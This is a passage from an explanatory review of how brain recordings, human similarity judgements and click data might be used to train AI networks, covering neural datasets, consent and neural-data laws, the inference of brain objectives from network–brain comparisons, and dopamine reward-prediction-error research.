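In a typical similarity task, people see three pictures and choose the two that are most alike. A network can learn from these choices if its similarities *S* are turned into probabilities:

$$P(\text{fox and wolf}) = \frac{e^{S_{fw}}}{e^{S_{fw}} + e^{S_{ft}} + e^{S_{wt}}}$$

The subscripts stand for fox, wolf and truck. If the network gives the fox and the wolf a similarity of 2 and the other two pairs 0, the probability of choosing the fox and the wolf is 0.79. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the pair the person chose, which is 0.24 for the fox and the wolf and 2.24 for either of the other pairs. Training then adjusts the similarities as it does for a brain-derived target.

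Muttenthaler and colleagues developed this approach in work published in 2023 and 2025. Mineault and colleagues describe a version in which researchers fit a teacher network to human choices, use it to generate a much larger set of human-like choices about ImageNet pictures, and then fine-tune large vision networks on that set. Like the encoding model in the mouse and monkey experiments, the teacher extends a limited amount of collected data to many new pictures.

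The fine-tuned networks matched human similarity judgements better, which was the goal of their training. They also became more robust and learned better from few examples, which is more impressive because these gains don't follow directly from the training.

Clicks can also substitute for brain recordings. In another experiment that Mineault and colleagues describe, people clicked on the parts of a picture that seemed important, and researchers trained a network's internal activity to emphasise the same parts. The network then relied less on fine detail, resisted adversarial attacks better and matched neurons in macaque inferior temporal cortex more closely. Other researchers had achieved much the same effects with brain recordings. Records of where people look and labels that express uncertainty ("probably a wolf, possibly a dog") are other cheap alternatives to neural data.

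fMRI might still improve a vision network more than similarity judgements do. The experiments with mice, macaques and human fMRI didn't include a network trained on people's judgements, so they don't show which works better. A fair test would use the same budget, network and photographs for both methods.

### Where recordings could still win

Neural recordings are more likely to be useful where behaviour reveals little. An experienced driver may slow down before a junction without being able to say why. A chess player's move shows which option the player chose, but not which others they considered or how close they came to choosing them.

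Mineault and colleagues suggest training a game-playing program to consider possible moves about as often as a human player does, as estimated from the player's neural activity. A language model could similarly learn to produce hidden "brain tokens" before writing its answer. They recommend recording people during games such as Diplomacy and poker, which involve cooperation and guessing what others are thinking, but knew of no attempt to fine-tune a model on such data.

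Donoso, who works at Ouroboros Neurotechnologies, proposes saving scarce recordings for the most valuable stages of training. Brain signals could supplement the human ratings that teach a model which answers people prefer, or the written examples that teach it to reason step by step. These are only proposals. Donoso also argues that existing recordings may become more useful as neuroscientists discover new signals in them. That is a reason to keep good archives, though neuroscientists can only find signals that the instrument picked up during the recorded tasks.

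The decoder is very hard to check in all these cases. If the driver can't report the judgement, the experimenters have no correct answers to fit a decoder to. They could use indirect evidence, such as when the driver brakes, how long a decision takes or where the eyes go. But if that evidence is good enough to validate the decoder, an engineer might train on it directly, without using a scanner.

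Neural data is therefore useful in fewer cases than it first seemed. It would be most useful where careful laboratory tests can reveal a hidden judgement well enough to fit a decoder, but repeating those tests for every training example would be impractical or would disturb the judgement.

### What has been recorded

Neural data suitable for training vision and speech models come mostly from a few public collections, but companies hold the largest stores of brain recordings. Participants in Neuralink's trials have streamed 50,000 hours of data in about two years, according to The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours*. Tom's Hardware's *Wearable sleep trackers are using your brainwaves to train AI models* puts the recordings held by consumer companies at tens of millions of hours.

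| Collection | Amount | What people were doing |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Scenes Dataset (fMRI) | 9,841 different photographs for one participant, most of them shown three times | Looking at photographs |
| Courtois NeuroMod (fMRI) | About 50 hours for one television series, plus other tasks | Watching *Friends* |
| *The Moth Radio Hour* (fMRI) | 6.4 hours from each of eight people | Listening to stories |
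| Podcast (ECoG) | Half an hour from each of nine patients | Listening to a story |
| Neuralink (implants) | Over 50,000 hours, more than 9,000 of them from one person | Using their implants |
| Consumer EEG | Tens of millions of hours | Sleeping, meditating and other everyday activities |

The largest collections are the least useful as training signals for other networks. Neural regularisation and brain-tuning both require each response to be paired with the picture or sound that produced it. An hour of sleep recording contains no such pairs, and Chip.pl notes that much of Neuralink's data had no detailed description of what the person was doing. Quality is also a problem, as Tom's Hardware reports that most consumer headsets have one to six electrodes, compared with 19 to 25 in typical clinical systems.

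The companies mainly use these recordings to build better decoders. A "brain foundation model" learns patterns from large amounts of unlabelled brain activity, and developers then adapt it to a specific task. The start-up Piramidal trained one on over 4 million hours of EEG. After further training on recordings from the Cleveland Clinic, it detected nine out of ten seizures in a pilot study. Neuralink's models cut calibration from ten minutes a day to ten minutes a week for some participants.

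Combining data from different people is harder. Chip.pl reports that models trained on several participants' pooled data haven't yet improved live use. However, Neuralink did transfer a model from one participant to another with 99% of its weights frozen, and the transferred model performed better than the second participant's existing decoder.

Better decoders could eventually help this research by extracting more signal from each hour of scanning. Neural recordings paired with words would help more directly. Tom's Hardware describes a San Francisco start-up that set out to collect 10,000 hours of neural data from thousands of people, along with their speech and text.

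### Many hours from a few people, or a few hours from many

A research group that can afford 96 showings of a photograph could show it 24 times to each of four people or once to each of 96. Suppose that people's true responses have a variance of 1 around the population average, and that noise adds a variance of 16 to each showing. With *P* people and *n* showings each, the variance of the estimated average is

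$$\frac{1}{P} + \frac{16}{Pn}$$

The variance of the estimated average response is 0.42 with four people and 0.18 with 96, so many people are better for estimating the average. For one person's own response, the variance is 16/*n*, where *n* is the number of showings to that person. That is 0.67 after 24 showings and 16 after one, so a few people with many showings each are far better for estimating individual responses.

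The formula assumes that researchers can match a voxel in one brain to its counterpart in another. But brains differ in their fine layout, so an encoding model needs a separate readout for each person, and fitting each readout takes hours of data. One noisy response from each of 96 people would give a good average in theory, but little that a network could use. Mineault and colleagues therefore recommend at least tens of hours per person, and ideally hundreds, with a head case to limit movement and a carefully optimised scanning procedure.

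A sensible compromise would be to record a few people for a long time to learn what brains have in common, and then record many others briefly. Brain-tuned adapters trained on three people worked almost as well for a fourth with only a new readout.

The right balance between the number of people and the hours of scanning per person also depends on what the network should learn. Three people may be enough for the sounds of speech, which most brains probably process in similar ways. They would be a poor sample for moral judgements, because people disagree about them, and scanning the same three for another hundred hours wouldn't make them more representative.

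### Can predicted responses replace recordings?

Meta's TRIBE v2, released in 2026, is an encoding model trained on brain recordings from many people watching films, listening to speech and reading. Its developers say it can predict responses to new stimuli, and sometimes the responses of people it has no recordings of. They also warn that such predictions still need experimental testing, according to IBM's *The brain in the machine*. If the predictions were accurate enough, a laboratory could generate as many training targets as it needed without a scanner.

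The number of targets would be unlimited, but the information about brains would not. A pollster can interview 1,000 voters, fit a model and predict the answer of every voter in the country. Those millions of predictions still depend on 1,000 interviews. Information theory expresses this limit as the data processing inequality:

$$I(B;\,\hat{R} \mid S) \le I(B;\,D \mid S)$$

Here *B* is how brains respond, *D* is the recordings used to train the encoder, and *R̂* is the encoder's predictions. *S* is everything else that went into the encoder, such as networks already trained on text and video. Given *S*, the predictions can't contain more information about brains than the recordings do, and they usually contain less because the encoder misses some of it.

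Predicted responses can still be easier to learn from than raw ones, as in the mouse experiment, and they can be generated for new pictures. Both advantages are consistent with the inequality, which limits how much information the predictions contain but not how easy that information is to use.

*S* makes results hard to interpret. According to IBM, TRIBE v2 works partly because activity inside large AI models often corresponds to brain activity, which encoding models exploit. A network trained on TRIBE's predictions would therefore learn partly from other AI models, which engineers can already do without brain data. To test whether the brain recordings help, researchers could fit the same encoder to shuffled recordings and train a second network on its predictions. They could credit the recordings only if the network trained with the properly fitted encoder performed better.

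Encoders may be most useful for deciding what to record, rather than for generating more predictions. Researchers could search thousands of film clips for those where two good encoders make different predictions, then scan people watching only those clips. This would make each expensive hour of scanning more informative.

### Consent

In November 2026 *Science* published an investigation, with the Pulitzer Center's AI Accountability Network, into how companies use recordings from consumer EEG devices. Interaxon, which makes the Muse headband for sleep and meditation, had trained an AI model on about 50,000 hours of customers' recordings. Its privacy policy hadn't explicitly mentioned this use. Interaxon says it removed names, email addresses and other identifying information, and it changed the policy after *Science* asked about it. Emotiv, which trains its own model partly on customers'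 data, also updated its policy and says it uses customers' data this way only if they opt in.

The practice may be hard to see from outside the companies. Mediafax's *Dispozitivele care monitorizează creierul sunt folosite pentru antrenarea AI, fără știrea utilizatorilor* reports that *Science* examined the policies of 57 companies. Four had no privacy policy, and 11 others had policies covering only website visitors. According to Tom's Hardware, more than two-thirds explicitly allowed data transfers in corporate deals without users' consent, so a buyer unknown to the customer could obtain their recordings.

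A corrected policy helps future customers more than past ones, because it is very difficult to remove a recording's influence from a model that has learned from it. A customer who would have refused can ask the company to delete the file, but deleting it does not change the trained weights.

Paying people for their data would make the exchange more open. According to Mediafax, the Chinese company MATRIX is developing a platform through which people could sell researchers and AI developers access to their sleep data. But specialists worry that people on low incomes might sell such data out of need.

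Consent is also harder to give freely when an employer asks for it. In January 2026, Military Times' *AI-powered military neurotech* reported on a $1.2 million project to test whether EEG headsets can track the mental fitness of US Air Force personnel. James Giordano, a neuroethicist at the National Defense University, argued that service members must be able to opt in or out at any time without penalty. The same condition would make sense for warehouse workers who wear headsets to produce training data for robots.

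People with implants have more bargaining power than headband users because a few of them provide so much of the data. According to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review report, trial volunteers led by Ian Burkhart have published guidelines asking researchers for payment, protection of their brain data and maintenance of their implants after trials end.

### Neural-data laws

Chile and four US states have passed laws that protect direct recordings of neural activity, according to Scientific American's *Do Brain-Decoding Devices Threaten People's Privacy?*. California and Colorado do this by classifying neural data as sensitive personal information under their consumer privacy laws.

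The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law. The main health-privacy law, HIPAA, regulates healthcare providers and doesn't cover most makers of apps and consumer wearables. Antonopoulos explains in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy* that the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive uses of neural data, and that its rule on health-data breaches probably applies too. But the commission can't directly regulate medical devices, which the Food and Drug Administration oversees, and it has to judge unfairness and deception case by case. An undisclosed use like Interaxon's could plausibly count as deceptive.

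International guidance is at an earlier stage. In October 2026 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, shared the main findings of a paper on governing brain data. According to LaCasse's *New OECD report examines neural data governance issues*, the paper offers recommendations for both research and commercial use.

A law that protects only neural recordings may also be too narrow. *Beyond neural data* (Magee, Ienca and Farahany, 2024) proposes a broader category, "cognitive biometrics", for data that reveal people's thoughts, feelings or intentions. A company could try to infer stress or attention from heart rate and eye movements without recording the brain. Those measurements are already cheaper than EEG, and protecting only neural data would give companies another reason to use them instead.

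## Inferring objectives by comparing networks with brains

The objective of visual cortex is unknown, and electrodes do not measure it directly. Researchers try to infer it using task-driven networks, which are trained to perform a task on ordinary data, without brain recordings. They train networks on different objectives, show the networks and an animal the same pictures, and fit an encoding model from each network to the recorded neural activity. If the network trained to recognise objects predicts that activity best, they infer that the neurons are optimised for something like object recognition.

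### Objectives, architectures and learning rules

An engineer who builds a network chooses an objective, an architecture (the number of units and how they connect) and a learning rule (the procedure that changes the weights). Some neuroscientists think these three components would also describe a brain well.

Of the brain's wiring, learning rule and objective, the objective looks the easiest to transfer to a machine. The wiring has to fit inside a skull, and the learning rule has to work with the signals that reach each synapse. Computers have neither limit, so an engineer who copied the wiring or the rule might copy only the compromises the brain makes to meet those limits. An objective is a formula that any trainable system can use. Mineault and colleagues place objectives at the computational level, which concerns what problem a brain solves rather than how it solves it. They hope that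 knowing the brain's objectives would help engineers specify what machines should do.

Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016), in *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience*, hypothesise that the brain optimises many cost functions, which differ between areas and change as a person develops. If so, there may be no single objective to infer, and a network trained from start to finish on one loss could match only part of the brain.

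### Object recognition and the ventral stream

The method's best-known success is in inferior temporal (IT) cortex, the last stage of the ventral stream. For *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex* (2014), Yamins, Hong and colleagues recorded from 168 sites in macaque IT while the monkeys viewed 5,760 images of objects such as boats, chairs and faces. The objects varied widely in position, size and angle, and the researchers chose the backgrounds at random so that the background gave no clue to the object's category.

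They then tested almost 6,000 small networks on the same images. The networks had random filters and differed in 57 settings, such as the number of layers. The researchers chose the settings in three ways: at random, by searching for networks that classified objects well, and by searching for networks that predicted IT well. Better classifiers predicted IT better in all three groups. The correlation was 0.55 for the random group and 0.78 for the group selected for classification. The best classifiers predicted IT as well as the networks selected to predict it, although the search that produced them used no neural data.

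Yamins and colleagues next built a larger network with four layers, choosing it for its performance on a separate set of objects. It explained 48.5% of the explainable variance at the median IT site, nearly twice as much as the best earlier model. Its middle layers also predicted responses in V4, the stage before IT.

IT neurons respond partly to categories, so perhaps any good classifier would predict their responses. The researchers tested this with a hypothetical model that knew every label perfectly. It predicted the responses better than chance but significantly worse than the network did, so the network had captured something about IT besides the categories. They concluded that good performance and a suitable architecture were both necessary. This qualifies the inference about objectives, because the first experiment had searched for better classification only by choosing between architectures.

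Another difficulty is that monkeys don't learn from thousands of labelled photographs. Zhuang and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised neural network models of the ventral visual stream*, tried self-supervised learning, which needs no labels. Typically, a program crops and recolours a photograph in two ways, and the network learns to represent the two versions similarly and other photographs differently. The best of these networks predicted responses in the ventral stream about as well as networks trained on labels. The method also produced brain-like representations from video recorded by cameras on young children's heads.

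This made the general theory more believable, since an animal could plausibly learn this way. But it also meant that the recordings gave no reason to prefer either of two quite different objectives.

### Why different features can get the same score

Ties are likely because of how encoding models work. Let *F* be a table of a network's activity, with a row for each photograph and a column for each unit. The encoding model predicts a neuron's responses as *F***w**, where **w** is a list of weights. Now take a second network whose table is *FA*, where *A* is an invertible matrix, meaning that it mixes the units in a way that can be undone. Give this network the weights *A*⁻¹**w**, and its prediction is

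$$(FA)(A^{-1}\mathbf{w}) = F(AA^{-1})\mathbf{w} = F\mathbf{w}$$

The two networks can make the same predictions. Ordinary least squares therefore gives them the same score on both old and new photographs, provided there are enough photographs to determine the weights.

Suppose a network has two units, one that responds to a dog's outline (*o*) and one that responds to grass (*g*). A second network has two units that respond to *o* + *g* and *o* − *g*. If a neuron's response is 2*o* + *g*, the first network predicts it perfectly with weights of 2 and 1, and the second does so with weights of 1.5 and 0.5, even though neither of its units responds to only the outline or only the grass.

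The score depends on the span of the features (the set of all their weighted sums), not on the objective that produced them. A network trained to name animals and one trained to match two crops of the same photograph both need the animal's outline, so their features may have nearly the same span.

Most researchers use ridge regression, which breaks the exact equality because it penalises large weights. If *A* shrinks the grass signal to a hundredth of its size, the second network needs a weight 100 times larger to use it, and the squared penalty on that weight is 10,000 times larger. Ridge regression can therefore distinguish features that vary strongly from those that vary weakly, but it can't detect a pure rotation, which changes the units but keeps the distances between photographs the same.

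In *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan (2025) used simulations to measure how often this leads researchers to the wrong model. They took 20 vision networks and fitted a linear map from each to 4.5 million human judgments about which of three pictures was the odd one out. They then used one fitted network to generate artificial judgments, made about as inconsistent as real people's, and tested how well all 20 networks could predict them. The network that generated the judgments should have predicted them best, but it did so less than 80% of the time, even with millions of training judgments.

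The success rate levelled off as the amount of data grew, so more data did not solve the problem. The linear map changes the geometry of each network's features, and some networks were too often the best match for data that others had generated. A less flexible map would make the networks easier to tell apart but would reduce accuracy. The method still did better than guessing, which would have succeeded only 5% of the time. But the simulations always included the correct model among the candidates, which no experiment on a real brain can guarantee.

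### Language, navigation and Brain-Score

Language models trained to predict the next word also predict brain responses to speech and text well, and many researchers have taken this as evidence that the brain's language system is optimised for prediction too. Antonello and Huth (2024) challenged this inference in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*. They found that features from a network trained to translate German into English predicted brain responses about as well as features from next-word prediction. Within a single language model, the layers that best predicted brain responses were not the ones best at predicting the next word.

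One proposed explanation is that both kinds of training produce a broad range of linguistic features, which the encoding models use. In the later experiments in *Far from the Shallow*, language models predicted brain activity mainly through features such as vocabulary and grammar, which fits this account. A high score for a next-word model is therefore poor evidence that people predict upcoming words, though they may well do so.

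The dispute over grid cells is about the choice of training setup, which comes before the comparison with brains. A grid cell is a neuron that fires when an animal reaches any of several places arranged in a regular triangular pattern. Several groups trained networks on path integration, which is tracking position by adding up one's own movements, and grid-like units appeared. This suggested that grid cells exist because brains need to path-integrate.

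For *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete trained thousands of such networks with different settings. Most learned to path-integrate, but few developed grid-like units. Whether these units appeared depended on details such as the shape of the simulated position signals that the networks had to output, which the researchers had chosen by hand. Sorscher and colleagues, who had worked on the original models, replied that their theory already specified which settings would produce grids, and that the failures came from other settings. Both sides may be right about the simulations, but if so, path integration alone does not explain grid cells. In 2023 Schaeffer's group obtained several sizes of grid, as real brains have, from a different, self-supervised objective, which added another possible explanation.

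In vision, the standard comparison is Brain-Score, a public benchmark that ranks networks by how well they match primate neural recordings and behaviour. *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* (Prince, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites surveys in which hundreds of networks with different architectures and objectives had correlations with high-level visual cortex within 0.1 of one another. Differences in architecture alone can also have little effect on the match. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well* (Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues) compared nine architectures on human fMRI responses to 62 object images, and all nine predicted the responses well once trained and fitted.

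Brain-Score's overall ranking isn't a reliable guide either. *How Aligned Are Different Alignment Metrics?* (Ahlert, Klein and colleagues, 2024) examined 80 networks with scores on 69 measures of similarity to people and other primates. The average correlation between measures was only 0.198. Behavioural scores accounted for 95.25% of the variation in the overall ranking, and neural scores for 33.33% (the two overlap). The top two networks overall ranked 71st and 75th on neural scores. Copying the objective of the top-ranked network would therefore have meant relying mostly on behavioural data.

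*Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026) gives a further reason not to infer the brain's objective simply from how well a trained network predicts brain responses. It compared networks with the fMRI responses of eight people who had viewed the same photographs. In some cases, a trained network and one with random weights predicted early and intermediate visual cortex about equally well. Because the random network was never trained on any objective, the trained network's score in those cases can't be evidence that the brain shares its objective.

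The two kinds of network did predict different parts of the response. The researchers had split the brain responses into dimensions that recurred reliably, and networks with the same total score could recover different dimensions. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) proposes another way to distinguish networks with equal scores, which is to compare how a network's similarity to a brain varies across brain regions with how the similarity between two people's brains varies across the same regions.

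### Better classifiers became worse models of IT

If the inferior temporal cortex (IT) is optimised for object recognition, progress in object recognition should produce better models of IT. Until the late 2010s it mostly did. Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023) found in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* that the trend had since reversed. In three sets of Brain-Score recordings, networks with higher ImageNet accuracy now tended to predict IT less well.

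They then tested 135 networks on more detailed recordings from two monkeys. The experimenters had moved each picture around so that the neurons responded to one part at a time, which produced a map of the parts that drove their responses. The trade-off appeared again. One network with 74.3% accuracy on ImageNet predicted the neurons' responses as well as a much larger one with 84.9%. Neither self-supervised nor adversarial training helped.

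This may be because, in the maps, the neurons responded strongly to faces, other objects and things that usually accompany faces, while the best-fitting units in the most accurate networks often responded to the background. Responding to the background is a shortcut, like identifying dogs by detecting grass, so IT's function could still be to recognise objects. An objective produces brain-like features only if the training data and architecture are also suitable.

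Linsley and colleagues avoided the trade-off by training six networks to emphasise the parts of a picture that people had clicked on. These networks predicted the neurons' responses significantly better than any of the others. The better match is weak evidence of what the brain optimises, because the clicks are a product of human vision, and a loss that includes them already contains part of what the comparison is meant to infer.

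The evidence is limited because each monkey saw only 14 pictures and the electrodes were in regions chosen for their response to faces. The Brain-Score recordings showed the same decline with far more pictures, but those pictures were in greyscale.

More recent work separates prediction from task performance by training networks directly on neural responses. Neuroscience News' *Mini-AI Decodes the Macaque Visual Brain* describes a large network that was trained on macaque responses and then compressed to about a thousandth of the size of leading models. The small version reportedly predicted responses in visual cortex better than any large system. *Compact deep neural network models of the visual cortex* (2026) reports strong compression for models of V1, V4 and IT. These networks were trained to predict neurons, which cannot be what the neurons themselves are optimised for, so a network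 can predict neural responses very well without sharing the brain's objective.

### Using networks to control neurons

Researchers who accept these criticisms have mostly responded with harder tests. Two good encoding models usually predict similar neural responses to natural photographs, so experimenters can design pictures for which the predictions differ, show them to an animal and see which model predicted its responses more accurately.

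Prince and colleagues fitted two versions of ResNet-50, one ordinary and one adversarially trained, to the responses of macaque IT sites to 800 photographs. Both predicted responses to new photographs about equally well. For each of five reliable sites, they then took ten photographs and made 11 versions of each, altered to raise or lower the site's response in even steps. They showed the monkey these pictures the next day.

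| | Ordinary ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| First monkey | 0.470 | 0.855 |
| Second monkey | 0.308 | 0.711 |

The figures are average correlations between the intended steps and the actual responses. The ordinary network mostly altered textures such as hair and fur, while the adversarially trained one altered the contours of faces. For pictures that one network predicted would excite a site and the other predicted would suppress it, only the adversarially trained network's predictions correlated positively with the actual responses.

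That experiment was small, with two networks and five sites per monkey, but a larger one gave a similar result. Wang (2025), in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, reports testing ten networks on neurons in V3, V4 and IT in five macaques. All but one made similarly accurate predictions, and the adversarially trained networks controlled the neurons most reliably. Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, applied a related method to whole populations of IT neurons.

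In May 2026, Wang, Prince and colleagues explained in *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* why a model can predict a neuron's responses well but control them poorly. To control a neuron, the program has to change the picture's features in the direction of the encoding model's weights, **w**. Natural photographs vary a lot in some features and very little in others, especially those for fine detail, so they hardly constrain the weights on the features that vary little.

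Suppose a neuron responds only to the first of two features, so its true weights are (1, 0), but regression estimates them as (1, 3). If the second feature varies only a hundredth as much as the first in photographs, the error barely affects the predictions, which correlate with the true responses at 0.9996. But altering a picture along (1, 3) changes the second feature, which the neuron ignores, three times as much as the first. The neuron's response then moves only 32% as far as it would if a change of the same size were made entirely to the first feature.

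The theory also explains why some networks whose own pictures couldn't drive neurons could still predict which of another network's pictures would. The other network's pictures stayed closer to natural ones, where the wrong weights cause little error.

Both versions of ResNet-50 had learned to name objects, but adversarial training also required that small changes to a picture not alter the answer. A plausible reading is that the ventral stream is optimised for stable recognition as well as accuracy on clean pictures. Stability could also come from the brain's wiring or from noise in its neurons, without being part of any objective. Adversarial training doesn't supply everything that is missing, because Reznik and colleagues found that robust networks still disagree with people about which category a picture belongs to. They note that pictures designed with a network can influence a brain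 even if the network matches the brain only partly.

Some tests of this kind don't need monkey experiments. *Small-scale adversarial perturbations expose key differences between ANN-based vision encoding models* compared encoding models of human visual cortex that all predicted responses to new photographs accurately. The normalised variance across models was 0.002 for accuracy and 0.025 for sensitivity to tiny changes in a picture, so sensitivity separates the models much better. Researchers still need to measure how much real brain responses change, however. *Universally Controversial Stimuli Reveal that Adversarial Robustness Improves DNN Prediction Accuracy* (Skrill, Feather and Norman-Haignere, 2025) used sounds designed to bring out differences between models, and reports that robust networks predicted responses across human auditory cortex more accurately.

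### Trying more objectives

A comparison can only identify the best of the objectives it includes. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* broadened the range by comparing many training tasks, including detecting edges, solving jigsaws and finding vanishing points, along with an untrained network of the same architecture. As the title indicates, networks trained on semantic tasks, which concern what a picture shows, matched V4 best. Keeping the architecture fixed makes it easier to attribute the difference to the objective.

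The objective that fits best also depends on the brain region. *STSBench* describes an experiment by Mineault and others on the dorsal stream, a visual pathway involved in processing motion. They compared networks trained to recognise actions with one trained to estimate its own movement, and concluded that the dorsal stream is optimised for estimating self-motion. This supports the suggestion that different areas have different objectives, although the experiment only showed that self-motion fit better than a few alternatives.

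Chalk, Tkacik and Marre (2021), in *Inferring the function performed by a recurrent neural network*, try to avoid guessing the network's objective in advance. They assume that each neuron responds in a way that drives the network towards rewarded states, and work backwards from the responses to the reward. The inferred reward should then predict how the neurons will adapt when the environment changes. Checking this prediction is a better test than measuring the fit to familiar data again, because two objectives that fit equally well now may lead to different behaviour later. The method still assumes that the neurons are optimising something.

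### Turning a measured property into an objective

An engineer could also borrow a property of brain activity without knowing what the brain optimises. The best-studied example is the way that activity spreads across dimensions. Stringer and colleagues (2019), in *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, recorded about 10,000 neurons at a time in mouse V1 while showing the animals 2,800 natural images. They found the pattern of activity that varied most between images, then the pattern that accounted for most of the remaining variation, and so on. The variance of the *n*th pattern followed a power law:

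$$\lambda_n \propto n^{-\alpha}, \qquad \alpha \approx 1$$

With an exponent of 1, the tenth pattern has a tenth of the variance of the first. Over 1,000 patterns, the first ten hold 39% of the variance. If the exponent were 2, they would hold 94%, leaving little for detail. If it were much below 1, the many weak patterns would dominate, and a tiny change to a picture could alter the response drastically. Stringer and colleagues showed mathematically that a smooth code needs an exponent above 1 + 2/*d*, where *d* is the number of dimensions in which the pictures vary. For natural images *d* is large, so the mouse's exponent is close to the limit. When mice saw simplified images with a small *d*, the variance fell faster, as the theory predicts.

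*A data-based large-scale model for primary visual cortex* proposes that this spectrum explains the robustness of a detailed simulation of mouse V1. Removing the simulation's layered structure reduced its accuracy more than making its neurons less diverse did, so its architecture also matters.

Nassar and colleagues (2020), in *On 1/n neural representation and robustness*, turned the power law into a training signal. They added a penalty to the loss that grows as a layer's variances depart from the 1/*n* pattern. A simplified version is

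$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \beta \sum_n \left(\frac{\lambda_n}{c/n} - 1\right)^2$$

where *c* sets the overall scale and *β* the strength of the penalty. If the tenth pattern should have a variance of 0.1 but has 0.3, it adds 4*β* to the loss, and training will shrink it. Small networks trained this way on images of handwritten digits resisted adversarial attacks better than ordinary ones. The influence also seems to run the other way, since Kong, Margalit and colleagues found that making networks more robust brought their spectrum closer to that of macaque V1.

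This method needs only one set of brain recordings, which the experimenters reduce to a single exponent that they can apply to any network and any set of pictures. However, the exponent contains almost no information about what the mouse saw. Reassigning every response to the wrong photograph would leave the spectrum unchanged. The gain in robustness therefore can't depend on how mice represent particular things, and an engineer could have found the same penalty by trying different exponents, without any mouse recordings.

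## Inferring reward functions from dopamine and behaviour

When researchers compare artificial networks with brains, several objectives often fit the brain data about equally well. Dopamine neurons offer more direct evidence about rewards, because the activity of some of them closely follows a quantity that reinforcement-learning programs use to learn. Researchers can try to calculate the underlying rewards from that activity. They can also look for rewards that would explain an animal's behaviour.

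### Temporal-difference learning

In reinforcement learning, the value *V* of a state is the total reward an agent can expect from that point on, with later rewards counting for less. A discount factor *γ* between 0 and 1 sets how much less. Temporal-difference learning updates its estimates of these values after every step, without waiting for the final outcome. When the agent moves from state *s* to state *s′* and receives a reward *r*, the program calculates

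$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

This is the reward prediction error. The program adds a fraction of it to *V*(*s*), so *V*(*s*) rises when things go better than expected and falls when they go worse.

Suppose a monkey sees a light (state A), waits a moment (state B) and then gets a drop of juice worth 1, which ends the trial. With a discount factor of 0.9 and all values at zero, the errors on the first trial are 0 for the step from A to B and 1 for the juice. After many trials *V*(B) has risen to 1 and *V*(A) to 0.9, so both errors are zero. The light now produces an error of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 when it appears, because the monkey can't predict it. If the juice then fails to arrive, the error at that moment is −1.

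Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, showed that dopamine neurons in the monkey midbrain follow this pattern. In the recordings they describe, a monkey received fruit juice for touching a lever when a light came on. At first, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days of training, they fired at the light and no longer responded to the juice. When a trained monkey made a mistake and got no juice, firing dropped below its usual rate at the time the juice should have come, more than a second after the light. Nothing in the room changed at that moment, so the monkey's brain must have kept track of when to expect the juice.

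The neurons responded similarly to juice and to a piece of apple. Their activity therefore seems to contain information about how good an event was compared with expectations, but little about the kind of reward.

Later experiments found a more exact match. *Updating dopamine reward signals* describes a multi-step task in which the chance of reward rose towards the end, so the discounted sum of future rewards was highest in the middle. The responses of monkey dopamine neurons closely followed the errors the theory predicts at each step.

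### One error or many

The formula contains a single prediction error, but dopamine neurons differ in which rewards they signal as worse than expected. In *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning* (2020), Dabney and colleagues analysed recordings from mice that received water rewards of varying size. Each neuron had its own reversal point, the amount of water at which its response changed from a dip in firing to a burst.

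Differences like these arise if neurons give different weights to good and bad surprises. Suppose a reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability. If a neuron's prediction rises three times as fast after good surprises as it falls after bad ones, it will settle at 0.75. The prediction of a neuron with the opposite bias will settle at 0.25. A reward of 0.5 is then a bad surprise for the first neuron and a good one for the second. Together, such neurons can represent the whole range of likely rewards instead of only the average. But a researcher who records a few of them and treats their activity as *δ* could get its sign wrong.

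Bad surprises are also harder to measure. *Dopamine, uncertainty and TD learning* (Niv, Duff and Dayan, 2005) points out that dopamine neurons fire slowly at rest, so their firing can rise much further than it can fall. Suppose a reward arrives half the time, giving prediction errors of +0.5 and −0.5, and negative errors appear in the recording at a fifth of their true size. The true average error is zero, but the recorded average is 0.2. Niv and colleagues argue that this asymmetry could produce a gradual rise in averaged firing that another group had interpreted as a signal of uncertainty.

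### Challenges to the prediction-error theory

The asymmetry makes dopamine activity harder to interpret, but other experiments raise doubts about whether this activity is a prediction error at all. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* reports three experiments in which researchers stimulated rats' dopamine neurons during learning. The rats learned which events followed which cues, whether or not those events were rewarding. The cues before the stimulation did not become valuable, as they should have if a burst of dopamine were simply extra value.

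Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022) propose a different theory in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*. They suggest that an animal learns mainly by looking back from a reward to what came before it, rather than by predicting forwards from a cue, and that dopamine reflects whether an event's cause is worth learning. Suppose a tone sounds 20 times and juice follows 10 of them, with no juice at other times. The forward probability, that juice follows a tone, is 0.5, and the backward probability, that a tone came before the juice, is 1. Bayes' rule converts one into the other, given how often tones and juice occur.

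The two theories make the same predictions for most standard experiments, so Jeong and colleagues designed 11 tests for which the predictions differ. In mice, they measured dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens core, a region that learning theories have long linked to prediction errors.

In one test, mice that had never been in an experiment received drops of sugar water at random times, on average every 12 seconds. Their dopamine responses grew as they received more drops, although prediction errors should have shrunk slightly as the drops became less surprising. In another test, the researchers taught mice that sugar water came three seconds after a tone, then permanently changed the delay to nine seconds. The mice soon adjusted the timing of their licking, but their dopamine response to the tone hardly changed, although the longer delay should have made the tone less valuable. When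 the researchers stopped giving the reward altogether, the dopamine response to the tone continued after the mice had stopped licking.

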